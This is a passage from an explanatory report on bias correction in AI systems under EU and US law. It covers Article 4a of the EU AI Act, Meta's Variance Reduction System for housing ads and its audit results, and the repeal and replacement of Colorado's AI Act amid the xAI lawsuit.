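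The AI Act of 2024 created such a legal basis in Article 10(5). It covered only providers, meaning companies that develop AI systems, whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The Act requires these providers to look for bias in their data and correct it, and Article 10(5) let them use special-category data where strictly necessary to do so.

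### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut companies' compliance costs. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Parliament passed the AI part by 423 votes to 57 on June 16, 2026, the Council adopted it on June 29, and it took effect on July 27. It is now *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

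The regulation deletes Article 10(5) and replaces it with a broader Article 4a. Six conditions apply to anyone who uses special-category data under the new article:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people see the data.
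4. It does not pass the data to anyone else.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
6. It records why it needed these data and why other data were not enough.

Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, the organizations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. A car insurer, whose pricing model the Act does not class as high-risk, can now use such data to check whether its prices overcharge an ethnic minority. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain "strictly necessary". The final text applies that requirement to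 all providers and deployers.

The permission in Article 4a applies retroactively from February 2, 2025. The duty of high-risk providers to look for bias, originally due in August 2026 for hiring and credit systems, will apply from December 2, 2027 for those systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Everyone else can still choose not to test their models for bias, because the regulation states that the wider permission creates no obligation. Weerts and colleagues had hoped that the AI Act would be a step towards a general duty to prevent discrimination.

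The part of the package that amends the GDPR is not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. They want to make it easier to train AI on personal data but still have to negotiate a final text with the Parliament.

### Testing for bias and deciding by group

Article 4a allows a company to process data on ethnicity to test for and correct bias. It does not amend the equality directives, so the company still may not use the data to decide who gets a job or a loan. The deletion rule also suggests that Article 4a does not permit such use, because the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but an aware model needs each new applicant's ethnicity as an input.

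Suppose the employer in the trainee example operates in the EU and the minority is ethnic. Using ethnicity data under Article 4a, the employer finds that its blind model underrates the minority's low scorers. It may not legally give the two groups different predictions or thresholds, but it can look for a new input, such as a practical exercise, that identifies the capable low scorers in both groups. If it finds one, it can use the ethnicity data again to check whether the new model has closed the gap, and then delete the data.

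If the minority were women in a male-dominated trade, the employer could record each applicant's sex without relying on Article 4a. It would still need a defense for accepting a woman and rejecting a man with the same test result. It could argue that it is choosing on merit because the woman is more likely to succeed. The man could answer, as Kokott did about insurance, that an average for women proves nothing about this woman. The cases on positive action would not help the employer, because its model would apply the difference automatically.

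## Government-required correction: Meta's housing advertisements and Colorado's AI law

European law lets companies use data on ethnicity to correct a biased model, but it requires few of them to. American governments have pushed companies harder in two cases. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements so that the people who see an ad resemble its intended audience in race and sex. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems do not discriminate. By 2026 the Justice Department had reversed its position and joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law, using an argument that also casts doubt on its settlement with Meta.

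### The case against Meta

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults in one city, but can usually afford to reach only part of it. Meta's algorithms select the users who see the ad by predicting who will respond. If white users have clicked more often on ads for suburban houses, the algorithms may show the next such ad mostly to white users, even though the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

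In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, in its first case about algorithmic bias under that law. It objected to three practices:

- Meta let advertisers choose who could see a housing ad by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics.
- A tool called Special Ad Audience found users who resembled a list the advertiser supplied, and took those characteristics into account.
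- The delivery algorithms relied partly on the same characteristics to decide who in the audience received the ad.

The department alleged disparate treatment, because Meta had designed algorithms that used protected characteristics, and disparate impact, because the results differed between groups. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022), but settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, withdrew the tool for housing ads and agreed to build a system to correct the delivery of those ads. The department reserved the right to go to trial if the system did not work.

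### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's engineers describe the resulting system in Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. The "variance" in the title is the gap between two sets of percentages, not statistical variance. The system repeats five steps while a housing ad runs.

1. It estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Each group's share of all the ad views in that audience is its eligible ratio.
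2. It counts the views of the housing ad itself. Each group's share of these is its delivery ratio.
3. For sex, it uses what users have told Meta. For race, it applies BISG, the surname-and-address method that lending auditors use. It adds random noise to the counts to make it harder for anyone to work out an individual's race or sex from them.
4. It calculates the variance from the two sets of ratios.
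5. When a user is about to see an ad, it can raise the housing ad's bid for that user.

The formula in the fourth step is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio of group g − delivery ratio of group g|.

Suppose the eligible audience for an ad is 45% white, 25% Black, 20% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's views are 55%, 20%, 17% and 8%. The differences are 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. To close the gap, Meta would have to shift a tenth of all views from white users to the other groups.

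The eligible ratio is based on ad views, not people. If an audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 10 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 30, the eligible ratio for women is 75%. An ad that goes half to men and half to women then has a variance of 25%, and the system will try to show it to more women.

The bid matters because ads compete in an auction for each space on the screen. An ad's total is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score. In a hypothetical auction, a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 2, for a total of 12. A shoe ad has a total of 13, so the user sees the shoe ad. If the system multiplies the housing bid by 1.2, the housing ad's total rises to 14 and it wins.

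A machine-learning program called the controller determines when to apply the multiplier. Meta trained it on past auctions, adding a point to its score for each view by a member of a group that had seen too little of an ad and subtracting a point for each view by a member of a group that had seen too much. Meta trained separate controllers for sex and race, and combines them with fixed rules.

The controller receives the latest direction of the gap for the groups and a string of numbers that summarizes the user, but never the user's race or sex. To raise the Black share of an ad's views, it has to learn which summaries tend to belong to Black users. Like the correction that rewarded long hair in the earlier hiring example, it favors people who resemble the underserved group. A Black user whose summary looks typical of white users may gain nothing.

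### Targets, results and costs

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for housing ads and chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, as outside reviewer. The targets set the share of ads whose variance must stay within 10%, and a lower share whose variance must stay within 5%. They rose in stages until the end of 2023. The table compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

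| Variance allowed | Target, ads with 300 or more views | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target by at least three percentage points. Guidehouse's calculation matched Meta's exactly, but it started from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also found that the results depend on the minimum probability required to count a race estimate. Meta uses 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable.

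Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, argue that Meta could meet these targets without helping many people. The targets count views, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count every ad equally, however many people it reaches. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used because Meta publishes their figures, the largest 19% had 79% of all views. Since 19% of the larger housing ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in theory leave most views uncorrected. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta exploited this gap.

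They then tested the system with real ads. They placed each ad twice for a day with a $20 budget, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex. The ads were for things other than housing, such as a hair treatment, golf, college courses and insurance, because Meta might have rejected an unlabeled housing ad.

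Without the system, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system. The result for race is overstated because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They used the average audience of the corrected ads as a substitute, and corrected ads naturally lie close to their own average. But the system clearly changed who saw the ads. The share of Black viewers of the hair ad fell from between 60% and 65% to about 43%.

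On average, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people with the system switched on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, including the group that the system was supposed to favor. Computer scientists call this "leveling down". These figures do not depend on the substitute for Meta's ratios, but they come from ads that had small budgets and were not for housing.

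Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in all the groups in nearly every comparison, and cost the advertiser less per person. Splitting the budget has the same legal weakness as separate thresholds in hiring, because Meta would be openly sorting users by race. The settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options that describe protected characteristics. Meta could do the splitting itself with its race estimates, as Imana and colleagues suggest, but a method that uses race only indirectly, within a summary of the user, is easier to defend in court, even though it works less well.

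### When the settlement's term ended

The parties told the court in January 2023 that the agreement would run until June 27, 2026, according to a Justice Department letter to the judge. After that date, the agreement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets, report to a reviewer or submit to court oversight. Meta can still run the system voluntarily, as it already did for employment and credit ads, which the settlement never covered.

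The voluntary version, for employment and credit ads, was weaker. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair ad as an employment or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, much closer to the figure without correction than to the figure for housing. This is only one ad, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference and that, without them, delivery of housing ads could move back toward the uncorrected figure.

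The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the federal government is unlikely to bring a new disparate-impact case because of Executive Order 14281, President Trump's 2025 order against that theory. A private group could sue, though it would need evidence about who sees the ads, which the reports to the reviewer regularly provided.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. The law required companies that develop AI systems for important decisions about people, such as loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions, and companies that use those systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using the systems also had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected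 applicant could not sue under it.

The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. The definition excluded a company's use of a system solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An employer could therefore have used an algorithm to find more Black engineers to invite to apply. The exception for expanding pools did not mention choosing among people who had already applied.

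Supporters of the Act had two main arguments. According to KYGO, they believed people should know when an AI system helps decide whether they get a loan or a job. They also argued that a company can find out how its own model treats different groups, which outsiders rarely see. Under the Act, the employer in the trainee example would have had a reason to check its blind model's results by group. Most American companies have no general duty to do this, and federal agencies have since stopped pressing them to.

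Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but voiced "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). He and Attorney General Phil Weiser warned against a patchwork of state rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026, but failed to agree on other changes.

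### The federal order and the lawsuit

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tells the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order cites Colorado's Act as a law that could make AI models give false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed Congress or the courts to do so. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Polis supported a ban and Weiser opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

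xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI argued that building a model is a form of expression and that the Act would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). This argument applies better to a chatbot's answers than to a credit score, which few people would regard as an opinion.

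The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, focusing on equal protection. In its announcement, the department (2026) objected that the Act required companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact and excused discrimination meant to advance diversity. It argued that companies have to consider race and sex to prevent unequal outcomes, so the state was making them discriminate.

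A senior official added that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". Whether they do depends on the data. Correcting the blind model in the trainee example makes its predictions more accurate. But the online lender in the audit would have to make its predictions less accurate or knowingly accept more risk to approve Black and white applicants at the same rate.

Colorado did not oppose the suit in the first weeks. Weiser's office declined to comment, and he then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines and cancel a hearing. On April 27 a magistrate judge ruled that the state could not penalize violations until 14 days after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

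### What replaced the Act

Colorado repealed the Act on May 14, 2026, before the pause ended, and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes it as more procedural.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Documents, notices and explanations |
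| Risk-management program and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Rejected applicants | Explanation, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must first give companies 60 days to fix a violation (for the first three years) |

The diversity exception ended with the Act that contained it. The exception had narrowed the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, and the new law, which is built on notices and explanations, has little need for it. A Colorado company that wants to use race to widen its applicant pool must now rely on general civil rights law, which was always the harder test. The old exception protected companies only from claims under the state's AI law, not from federal claims.

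The new law gives applicants some help against a wrong prediction, but less against a biased model. If a blind model rejects a capable minority applicant, she can ask for an explanation and correct mistakes in her record, but she cannot tell from her own file that the model is at fault.

Weiser must finish the detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. He held a hearing on his proposals on October 26, 2026. Technology, banking and other business groups asked him to revise the proposals because they thought the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

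The xAI case was still open in October, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws, thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot. Lawyers at one firm expected both xAI and the department to challenge the new law as well, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The free speech claim could carry over because the new law also compels companies to disclose information, but the new law contains much less to challenge on equal protection grounds. The administration has kept using the old Act as an example, naming it in a July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

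### How much of the equal protection argument courts have accepted

Part of the department's argument is well supported. A state that sorts people by race must pass strict scrutiny, and it cannot get private parties to do the sorting for it. In *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), the Supreme Court stopped Mississippi from lending free textbooks to racially segregated private schools, because a state may not induce others to do what the Constitution forbids the state to do.

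In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court reviewed rules under which the broadcasting regulator compared each radio station's staff with the local workforce and reviewed stations with few minority employees more closely. The court held that the rules pressured stations to hire by race and that this pressure was enough to trigger strict scrutiny, and it struck the rules down. The decision does not bind courts in Colorado, but it is the department's best precedent.

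The department also needs to show that a duty to prevent disparate impact creates this kind of pressure, which the Supreme Court has not decided. Justice Scalia raised the question in *Ricci* and left it open. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It warned that numerical quotas would raise serious constitutional questions, but added that "mere awareness of race" in dealing with housing problems does not make a policy unlawful. Colorado's Act set no numerical targets. A company could comply by testing its model, finding that one input misjudged a group and replacing that input for everyone. Lower courts have allowed public bodies to do something similar. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions rules, which opponents said the school board had adopted to change the racial mix, and the Supreme Court declined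 to hear the case.

The word "unlawful" in the Act's definition also helps the state, because a racial gap alone does not break employment law. On this reading, Colorado added a duty to look for violations of existing rules, and the department is really objecting to disparate-impact law as a whole. Two months after joining the xAI case, the department made the same argument against federal employment guidelines. It can reply that companies will equalize their numbers to avoid an investigation, as the radio stations might have done, rather than wait for a court to decide whether a gap is justified. Colorado repealed the Act before anyone could test that prediction.

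The exception for diversity was easier to attack. If strict scrutiny applied to it, it would almost certainly fail, because the 2023 admissions ruling accepts remedies for specific, identified discrimination and not for "historical discrimination" in general. It is less clear that strict scrutiny would apply, since the state only permitted companies to act and did not require it. The precedents point both ways:

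- In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California measure that gave property owners a right to refuse buyers for any reason, because it encouraged racial discrimination.
- In *Moose Lodge v. Irvis* (1972), it held that a state does not become responsible for a private club's racism by giving the club a liquor license.

The Act's exception looks closer to the second case, because it created no right to discriminate, left federal civil rights law in place, and concerned only the pool of applicants. But widening the pool can still harm some people. In a 2001 case about the broadcasting regulator's revised rules, the same appeals court reasoned that stations have limited money for recruitment, so if the government pushes them to spend it on reaching minorities, some white people who would have heard of a job will not.

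That reasoning applies more directly to Meta's housing ads than to Colorado's Act. The government required Meta's correction and set numerical targets by estimated race for a limited number of ad views, so showing an ad to more Black users means that some white users do not see it. The system's adjustments for sex would be easier to defend because courts review sex classifications under intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding standard.

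Meta and the department could answer that the system only corrected a distortion that Meta's own algorithms had introduced, which comes closer to a remedy for identified discrimination than anything in the Colorado Act. But Meta denied the discrimination and settled before a court could find any. The judge who approved the agreement did not have to decide whether the government's evidence was strong enough to justify a remedy based on race.
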